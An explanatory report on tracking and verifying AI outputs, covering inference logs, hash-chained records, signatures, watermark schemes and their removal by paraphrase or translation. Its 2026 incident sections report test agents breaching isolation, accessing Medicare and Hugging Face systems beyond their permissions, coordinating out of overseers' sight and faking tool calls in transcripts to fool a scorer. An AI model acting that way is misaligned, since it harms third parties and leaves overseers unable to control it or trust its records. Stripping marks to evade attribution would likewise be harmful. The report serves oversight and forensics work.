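# Tracking and verifying the outputs of deployed AI models, and what open release changes

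## What it means to track and verify a model's outputs

Tracking a model's outputs means keeping, or recovering later, a link between an output and the model that produced it, and in some cases the person who asked for it. Verification means checking a claim about how an output was produced, for instance that it came from the model a customer paid for. An auditor who has tested one version of a model would like to know that the same version is still running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that the test results no longer hold once the model is modified. A newspaper editor may only want to know whether a machine wrote a letter sent to the paper.

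### One email, three tasks

Suppose a letting agent wants to know when a landlord has to return a deposit, so she asks a hosted model (one that an operator runs and users access through a service). She copies the reply into an email, changes a few words and sends it to a tenant, who suspects that no human wrote it.

Logging means recording a model's inputs, outputs and actions when they occur. The operator's log could show that the service returned a particular text to the agent's account at 10:14 that morning, but not what she did with the text afterwards. If a search of the log found nothing, a model could still have written the email, since she could have used another company's. The log may also be wrong. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with attackers who smuggle a model's parameters out of a data centre in its outputs, describes two ways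 this can happen. Some outputs may be sent without being recorded, or the log may contain what the model would have written when something else was sent.

Attribution starts with only the email. A statistical test or a hidden mark might show the tenant that the text probably came from a certain model, but not who asked, what the question was or which words the agent changed. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), a protocol for identifying the unnamed model behind a service, ranks identifications by how specific they are, from family to version line, variant and exact checkpoint (one saved state of a model), and calls the last rarely attainable. An auditor following that protocol can put questions to the model, while the tenant has only one email to work from.

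Inference verification checks a claim that a particular output came from a particular model, run with particular settings on a particular input. If the agent kept her question and the unedited reply, a checker could test whether the operator ran the model it advertises. A pass would not show that the advice about deposits was correct, and it would not identify the agent. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that matching a model's internal numbers proves only that the model could have processed the text. A dishonest operator can write any text, run it through the right model afterwards and hand over matching numbers.

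*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists access to user logs, verification of model properties and verification of AI-generated content as separate research problems. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator evidence of what a system is doing, from verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is trustworthy. An operator can monitor a system extensively without providing that assurance.

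### How a model produces text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and a program that calculates with them. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the calculation, a forward pass, turns the tokens so far into a list of scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A second procedure, the sampler, uses the scores to pick one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this repeated choosing "decoding".

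A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the choice is. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the text so far is "The landlord must return the" and only three tokens can come next, *deposit*, *money* and *keys*, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, *deposit* rises to 87%. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls greedy sampling.

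The randomness comes from a number generator, and a starting value called the sampling seed determines all of its output. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern serving programs use the Gumbel-Max trick. The program draws one random number $g_i$ per token and picks the token with the largest $\ell_i + T g_i$. If the draws in the example are 0.1, 1.6 and −0.3, the totals at temperature 1 are 2.1, 2.6 and −0.3, and the next word is *money*. The seed matters for verification because anyone else with the same weights, input, settings and seed gets the same draws and should also arrive at *money*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program that lets users set a seed for each request.

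In practice the repetition is not quite exact. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Thinking Machines Lab explains that on a shared server, this order varies with the number of requests being processed at once. The differences are tiny and change the chosen token only when two totals are nearly equal, but once one token changes, the rest of the text can differ too.

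Quantization is a similar change that operators make deliberately. They store each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and money but shifts the logits somewhat. A customer reading a single reply would be unlikely to notice the change. With the seed fixed, Karvonen and colleagues often found that over 95% of the tokens from a slightly misconfigured model matched those from the correct one.

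### Who controls the computer

The developer trains the model. The host, which may be the same company, runs it and answers the user's requests. An outside verifier, who might be an auditor, a regulator or a rival government, checks claims about the run. A later reader, like the tenant, sees the text but has no access to anything else. Writers on verification usually call the host the provider or the prover. The verifier does not need an official role. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the verifier is the client, who asks a server that may be untrustworthy to run a model on a query.

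With a hosted model, the host controls the computer, the decoding step and the log. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that the host can therefore serve the promised model, a quantized version or a cheaper model, or switch among them between requests, while the client sees only the returned text and some standard metadata. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outside observers cannot, in general, determine which part of the host's system is responsible for an output's characteristics.

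Open weights are model parameters that a developer has published for download. Anyone who downloads them controls the computer, the decoding and the log, and so can turn off logging, replace the sampler or train the weights further. Ansari observes that when a model runs on a private machine with no network supervisor, there is no common point at which to monitor it. The argument that open release defeats tracking starts from this observation. But publishing the weights also helps with verification, because the method of Karvonen and colleagues requires them. Customers can use it to check a company that hosts an open model (such hosts do differ in quality), but not one that keeps its weights secret.

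### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a very different hash. If the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A signer creates a digital signature by combining a secret key with a message, usually using the message's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the owner of the secret key signed exactly that message.

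A commitment fixes a statement before anyone checks it. For example, a host can publish a hash of its weights without revealing them, and it cannot later claim that the hash was of different weights. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses this idea in a scheme for rival states. The verifying side at first receives only signed hashes of what the other side's computers did. It may later demand a random selection of the underlying records, which the other side must open inside a secure environment.

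If the host in the example had signed its reply, the agent could forward the original and the tenant could check it. The agent's edited version would fail the check, even if she had only moved a comma. The signature ties the text to the host's key but doesn't prove which model wrote it, since a host can sign a false statement. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) narrows this gap for a system in which one model rewrites another's answers. Its signed hash covers both the rewriting model and the released text, so nobody can substitute another model or text unnoticed.

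A host could keep the promised weights but alter the sampler, and a commitment to the weights alone would not reveal the change. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* therefore proposes a single commitment to the weights, the sampler settings, the serving code, the rules that filter or steer the output, and a time.

### Reading the error rates

Hash checks give a yes or a no. Most other tests give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as suspicious. The false positive rate is the share of honest or unmarked cases that score above that threshold. Even at a rate of 1%, most flagged replies can be honest if fraud is rare. If 1,000 out of a million replies are fraudulent, a test with that rate that catches every fraud also flags 9,990 honest replies, so only about one flagged reply in eleven is a fraud.

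AUC, short for area under the curve, summarizes a test's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A test with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that matter in practice, so Karvonen and colleagues report AUC at a false positive rate of 1%.

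Their main result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 output tokens. This result depends on the number of tokens, since a single token rarely gives enough evidence to decide, and on which cases count as honest. When the researchers accepted several kinds of hardware as honest, the range of honest variation grew, and for one of their three models the standard score could no longer reliably detect a host using a temperature of 1.1 instead of the promised 1.0.

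### Reliable against whom

Accidental faults are the easiest problem for verification to handle. In August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude models. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Because nobody was trying to evade a test, a sensitive, continuous comparison with a known good version would probably have been enough to detect the problem.

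A provider who swaps models to cut costs will adapt to the test. *One Token Is Enough* describes three levels of effort: swapping the model and hoping not to be caught, recognising known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, and imitating the genuine model's answers to test questions in general. Money limits such a provider, because the fraud saves nothing if faking the evidence requires running the full model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is the case for checks on a model's internal numbers.

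A user who wants to hide can't control the host's log but can do anything with the text once it arrives. The letting agent could paraphrase the reply, open an account under another name or run an open model at home. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and judged thirteen adequate against a user of low capability, six against one of medium capability and three against a state-level user. These ratings are one author's judgements, and a second rater re-scored only seven of the mechanisms, solely on how ready they are to deploy.

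Ansari rates none of the twenty controls adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and seventeen inadequate, mostly because such a state can work on its own machines, outside the commercial platforms where the controls operate. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise says it is probably not enough to rely mainly on statements signed by trusted hardware inside an adversary's data centre. Cankaya is more hopeful. A state that has joined an agreement wants to cheat unnoticed, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the gain. A verifier who inspects one record in a hundred at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of 500 forged records. Cankaya concedes that a failed check does not reveal whether the cause was evasion, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, so a cheating state can always claim a malfunction.

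Inspecting records also cannot detect computation that left no record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking that declared uses of computing are what their owners claim from checking that there are no undeclared ones. The difference is whether a party wants to prove something or must be made to reveal it. A willing party will publish commitments, share seeds and sign its outputs. Anthropic, for example, has publicly committed to developing a prototype that signs outputs so that they can be attributed to a specific set of weights. Even a willing party has secrets, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme must protect those of both sides.

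A party that doesn't want its outputs traced can withhold the evidence. The letting agent can keep the signed reply to prove where her text came from, or delete the signature to hide it. A missing signature proves nothing while most text is unsigned. Self-reporting cannot solve this problem, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) acknowledges that it does not replace external oversight. Between states, Baker and colleagues note, inspectors could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That works only if inspectors know whom to ask. Baker and colleagues limit their own proposals to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so the proposals do not cover the letting agent's use of a model on her laptop.

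## Logging what a hosted model does

When a letting agent asks a hosted model about deposits, the host could record only the time and her account number. That would be enough to bill her, but not to settle a dispute about what the model told her. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, times, model versions, errors and tool calls, which are requests the model makes to other programs, such as search engines. An outsider who wants to repeat the run needs slightly more information.

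| Item | In the letting agent's entry | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:07 on 3 March | To match the entry with other people's records |
| Account | Her customer number | To find out who asked |
| Model version | A hash of the weights | To load the same model |
| System prompt | The host's standing instructions, which she never sees | To rebuild the full input |
| Input | Her question and the conversation before it | To rebuild the full input |
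| Settings and seed | Temperature 0.7, seed 48213 | To repeat the random choices |
| Tool calls | One search of a government website, with its result | To see what the model did outside the conversation |
| Output | The reply before she edited it | To compare it with the email |

Logging search results matters because the website may have changed by the time anyone repeats the run. Storage is rarely an obstacle to logging ordinary chats. A 500-token reply takes up about two kilobytes, so a billion of them would fit on a two-terabyte disk.

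### Chaining the entries

A host that keeps its entries in an ordinary database can change them later without leaving a trace. To make changes visible, the host can hash each entry $e_i$, append the result to the previous link of a chain and hash the pair:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(e_i)).$$

$H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means that one string follows the other. If the host alters entry 40, the hash of that entry changes, which changes link 40 and every link after it. Deleting an entry or swapping two has the same effect.

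The host could still recalculate every link from 40 onwards and present a consistent new chain, but others would notice if they already held a later link. The host therefore has to give the newest link to outsiders, for example by publishing it every hour. That link, typically 32 bytes long, fixes everything before it, so the host can rewrite only the current hour's entries without being noticed. The host can also delete old conversations without breaking the chain, by erasing the text of an entry and keeping its hash. A careful host adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who saw the hash of a short message could guess the message and test the guess.

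Chaining log entries does not reveal that the host left a request out of the log. Suppose the host answers three requests and records only the first and the third. The chain then has two valid links. Numbering the entries doesn't help, since the host numbers only what it records. Chaining also doesn't detect an entry that was false when the host wrote it.

Customers can help detect missing log entries if the host sends a signed receipt with each reply. A customer can later demand proof that the log contains her entry. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps browsers check websites' certificates, works roughly this way. It arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree instead of a line, so proving that one entry is among a billion takes only about 30 hashes. But receipts help only if someone outside the host has a reason to keep them. When a company runs a model for its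 own purposes, nobody outside the company holds a receipt, and an inspector who wants a complete log would have to tap the data centre's network links.

### What hosts must keep and what they do keep

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. High-risk systems include those for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A chat about a deposit falls into neither group, so Article 12 does not require a record of it.

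Article 12 prescribes exact log contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the company that builds the system largely decides which events are relevant. The article does not mention seeds, system prompts or protection against later changes. *Record-Keeping*, by engineers at the AAI Institute, interprets the article as calling for an inference log, which a company can use to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to notice when a system's behaviour drifts.

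Article 19 requires the company that builds the system to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses it. Each is responsible only for the logs it controls. These duties do not apply yet, because the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

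Even a full log of inputs and outputs may not meet the requirements of Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues this about high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, where many serious failures come from confusion over roles or from poor oversight. A log might show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not whether she had opened the application. No court has ruled on this reading because the duty is not yet in force.

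Outside the high-risk category, retention depends mostly on the host's terms and on general privacy law. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI kept text sent through its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved business customers could get a zero-retention contract, which kept their text out of the abuse-monitoring logs. The same year, Anthropic introduced five-year retention for the chats of consumers who let it train on them, and kept the 30-day period for those who refused. Companies revise such terms often. A customer with a zero-retention contract can still keep its own logs, but an investigator can get the text only if the customer has kept it and is willing to share it.

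### Following an agent beyond the host

The letting agent's reply ends up in an email. An AI agent (a model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through other programs) also leaves traces on other people's computers. A website's owner can see a request arrive but usually can't tell which log entry corresponds to it, or whether a log exists.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier tells the other party whether an AI agent is involved and which one. Chan and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of watermarks, the hidden marks in text or images, because it would apply to everything an agent does, including its use of outside services. Activity logs would record how agents interact with one another and with tools, and help people trace effects that appear only later or are spread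 over many places. They outline several versions of each measure, which differ in how much they reveal and how far they intrude on users.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent now signs its requests to websites, so a site can check where they came from. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) sets out what businesses need from an index of agents. Administrators should be able to look up an agent's name, owner, permissions and decentralised identifier (one that does not depend on a central registry), and see which tasks it completed, when, and how long they took. Companies that sell their agents' work also need these records to send accurate invoices.

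Agents are in some ways easier to track than human employees, because developers can design them to record their own activity automatically. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that they also work at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring cannot match. Identifiers are also limited because the host can attach one only to requests that leave by a route it controls, and in both of the 2026 incidents below, agents did things their operator had not intended.

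### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public files while researching medical spending in an internal test. The files were on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The government's systems did not detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

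Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a fairly exact timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the message the following afternoon, 84 days after the access.

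The records let OpenAI tell the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records or credentials, but the reliability of that finding depends on how complete the records of the model's activity are. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not emailed, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

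If OpenAI had deleted these records after 30 days, as its 2025 terms provided for customers' text, it might have had nothing to search by August. The EU's six-month minimum would have been long enough, but it probably would not have covered this agent even if it had been in force in Australia, because the Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market.

Longer retention would not have shortened the delay. At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it should have given notice with partial information.

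Reviewing logs late is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs to have its models review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and Information Age reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had alerted the government of New South Wales to a more recent breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

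### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident left a much larger record, which outsiders have examined. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using such a board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, and it resumed cyber evaluations two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted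 from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. After a further alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved.

The delay here came more from failing to see what the records meant than from not reading them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The company has since expanded a system that examines agents' written reasoning and actions, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI is judging the system on an incident whose signs it already knows.

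The connection to Hugging Face became clear when the two companies compared records. OpenAI had found credentials that its agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Account names were less useful inside OpenAI because, until early July, many research runs shared one credential for the server where agents left messages. OpenAI could not tell from an entry under that credential which agent had made it.

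Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions by matching the agents' logs from an outside machine with logs from its own platform (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). It needed an AI model to help read the logs. Tom's Hardware reports that two of Anthropic's hosted models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights. In this case, published weights made it easier to track what hosted models had done.

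OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one person from Redwood Research to investigate. They received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators could follow how the plan spread by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They could also read the reasons agents gave for joining, which a log of network traffic would not contain.

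The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To measure completeness, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this check only because the board was a second record of the same events, and an investigator with only one log, however well chained, has nothing to compare it with.

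Some entries were also false. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler cases. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, since they were false when the system recorded them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights on the server, so the investigators could not rule out that messages had been changed or deleted. A hash chain would have shown whether this had happened if someone had stored its links out of the agents' reach.

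The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, and no human team could have read them all in six days on site. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free API credits and gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators admit they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

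The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, search training data and run the models themselves. They could not run the main model in this incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it.

### The cost to users

OpenAI could share these transcripts fairly freely because they came from its own tests. Customers' chats are more sensitive because they include medical worries, contracts and disputes with landlords, and a court can order a host to hand over whatever it has kept.

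In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order was part of a copyright suit by *The New York Times*. It did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or those with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Most of the people who wrote those chats had no part in the dispute, and many had relied on OpenAI's promise to delete chats after 30 days.

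Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, proposes keeping the chats from the host as well. Hosts would make every run pass through safety filters and audit logging inside a protected part of the processor, instead of collecting personal data and monitoring chats.

Another approach limits what the people who analyse a log can see. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation and groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group without personal details, and the system discards groups that contain too few people. Analysts can see, for example, that many users ask about rental deposits without reading what any one of them wrote. This works well for finding common uses and large patterns of abuse, but is much less suited to rare events. If an agent opened forbidden files in one run among billions, that run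 could fall into a group so small that the system discards it. To tell Services Australia which files its model had read, OpenAI needed the record of the specific run.

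## Watermarks and signed labels on the outputs of hosted models

The tenant who receives the letting agent's email cannot search the host's log, so any evidence has to come with the text. The host can provide this evidence with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector with the right key can recognise later. Fernandez's *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) traces the name to thirteenth-century Italian papermaking. Wires in the mould left thin lines in the sheet, and makers used them as trademarks.

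### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple scheme that later studies still use as a yardstick. It changes the sampler and leaves the weights alone. For every new token, the host's program does four things:

1. It hashes the preceding token together with a secret key and uses the result to seed a number generator.
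2. With that generator, it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list.
3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. It picks the next token as usual.

In the earlier example, "The landlord must return the" could continue with *deposit*, *money* or *keys*, at 67%, 24% and 9%. If only *money* is green and $\delta$ is 2, the probability of *money* rises from 24% to 71%. If *deposit* had been nearly certain, with a logit of 10 instead of 2, it would have kept a probability of about 99.9% despite the bonus. The watermark therefore appears mainly where several words would fit, in what engineers call high-entropy text.

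The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the list at each position from the preceding token and counts the green tokens. Someone who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about a share $\gamma$ of the time. If $g$ of $T$ tokens are green, the score is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. Take a 200-token email and $\gamma = 0.5$. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the email contains 130, $z$ is about 4.2. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 90,000 times, so a detector with its threshold there would wrongly flag about 11 in a million unmarked texts of this length.

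The figure of 11 comes from approximating coin tosses with a bell curve, and an exact count gives about 13. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) colours each token independently so that an exact test applies. Both figures assume that every token is an independent toss, but tokens in repeated phrases are not. If *Obama* is green after *Barack*, an article that names him thirty times gains thirty green tokens from a single toss, and a human journalist's article could exceed the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variation in which the host makes the green list depend on several preceding tokens. These longer sequences repeat less often, but each edited word changes more of the lists that follow it.

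At a threshold of 4, the detector found 98.4% of the marked 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. The marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens. Most of the texts that the detector missed had low entropy, and were typically passages that the model had memorised.

### Marks that leave the odds unchanged

A green list makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's original probabilities. Another family of watermarks changes only where the random numbers come from. Many serving programs add a random draw to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. A host can instead calculate those draws from a secret key and the last few tokens. Averaged over all possible keys, *money* still comes up 24% of the time. The detector recalculates the draws and checks whether the chosen tokens tended to have high draws. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark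 works* (2026) compares this method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die, and traces this family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three rounds. The program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The key and the preceding four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The scores don't depend on the model's probabilities, so, averaged over keys, both candidates in a pair are equally likely to win and the original probabilities stay the same. But the winners have more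 1s than expected by chance. The detector averages the scores over the whole text, and unmarked text should average near 0.5.

This holds only on average. With one fixed key, the same context always gives the same scores, so replies to the same question vary somewhat less than they would without the mark. Dathathri and colleagues accept this loss of variety to preserve the quality of each reply. They also describe a stronger setting, with more than two competitors per match, that makes the mark easier to detect but shifts the model's probabilities.

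Before adopting the watermark, Google sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text over roughly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. On a smaller model, the tournament added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token. The live experiment did not measure how often a detector finds the watermark after people have edited the text.

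Two years later, text watermarks are becoming normal among the large hosts, mainly because of EU law. Google DeepMind describes marking text from the Gemini app and website, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released its text-marking code. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises the mark on every model launched since 2 August 2026, including when customers use the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as supported and says it is working on older models. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had concentrated on images and audio. On 5 October, OpenAI announced in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its marking to text in the EU.

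Claude's mark contains nothing about the user, so the tenant could never use it to find out who typed the question. Each host also has its own key, so Claude's detector cannot recognise Gemini's text. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, suggests a central service that would pass a text to every participating host's detector. But if ten detectors each wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, the service would wrongly flag about one in 100.

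For now the tenant could not run the check anyway, because Anthropic offers its text detector only to eligible organisations such as regulators, newsrooms and universities. Anyone who gets a result must also trust the host, which holds the key and might want to deny generating an embarrassing text. *VOW* (2026) addresses this with a detector whose positive result shows that the text is consistent with a key the host has committed to.

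### Length, editing and translation

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts because the share of green tokens varies more by chance. To reach $z = 4$ with $\gamma = 0.5$, a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 56% green tokens, a text of 200 needs 64%, and a text of 50 needs 78%. The marked texts of Kirchenbauer and colleagues averaged 80%, so many similar texts of 50 tokens would fall below the 78% needed.

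A watermark in a long text can survive a good deal of light editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate the worst case for a 1,000-token text under a strict version of their scheme, which never picks a red token. If an editor who knows the lists changes 200 tokens to do the most damage, $z$ is still about 6.3. The agent's few changed words would have little effect on $z$ in a text of that length.

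Paraphrasing is different because it replaces most of the wording at once. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) had a small model rewrite watermarked texts and kept only the rewrites that stayed close in meaning. They tested three watermarking methods, including Unigram, which uses the same green list throughout.

| Method | Marked texts missed before editing | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged |
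|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 21 of 30 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 24 of 30 | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

The middle column's results rest on few texts, because the detectors had found only nine, five and six originals. The 100 green-list paraphrases, for example, are all variations on nine originals. Tamim and Khan also used a public toolkit's version of SynthID-Text with a fixed threshold, and Google's own system may do better. All 24 SynthID-Text misses fell into a band that the detector labels "uncertain".

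The first column is more surprising, given the 98.4% in the original green-list test. The choice of model probably explains part of the gap. Dathathri and colleagues point out that more advanced models and models trained on human feedback tend to have more predictable next words, which leaves less room for a watermark. WaterPark, a larger 2025 comparison by Liang and colleagues that Tamim and Khan summarise, also found that detection depends on the model. Under identical attacks, detectors caught 86% of green-list texts from OPT but only 33% from LLaMA3.

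WaterPark reports less extreme but still poor results for SynthID-Text, whose detection rate fell from 99.8% on clean text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single pass through ChatGPT brought the detection rates of all ten methods in the comparison below 30%. *VOW* tested its own mark against synonym replacement and paraphrasing, and likewise limits its claims to relatively intact text.

Translating a text with a program that adds no watermark replaces every token. A 200-token translation should then contain about 100 green tokens, like any unmarked text, so its expected $z$ is 0. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He et al., 2024) tested three methods and found that translation reduced detection to about the level of guessing. Translating with Claude adds a mark instead, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. A letter that a person wrote in Polish comes out in English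 with Claude's mark.

### Could any watermark survive?

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no design can fix this if the aim is a strong watermark. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without substantially damaging the text. Their result holds even when the attacker has no key and does not know which scheme the host uses.

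The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the original request. It also assumes that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, in sufficient number, can lead from the original to practically any other good answer. The argument works because every detector needs a low false positive rate. Only a tiny share of the good answers to a question about deposits, for example, can count as marked, or the detector would flag many answers that people had written themselves. An attacker who makes enough small changes, keeping only those that preserve quality, ends up with something close to a random good answer, which is almost certainly unmarked.

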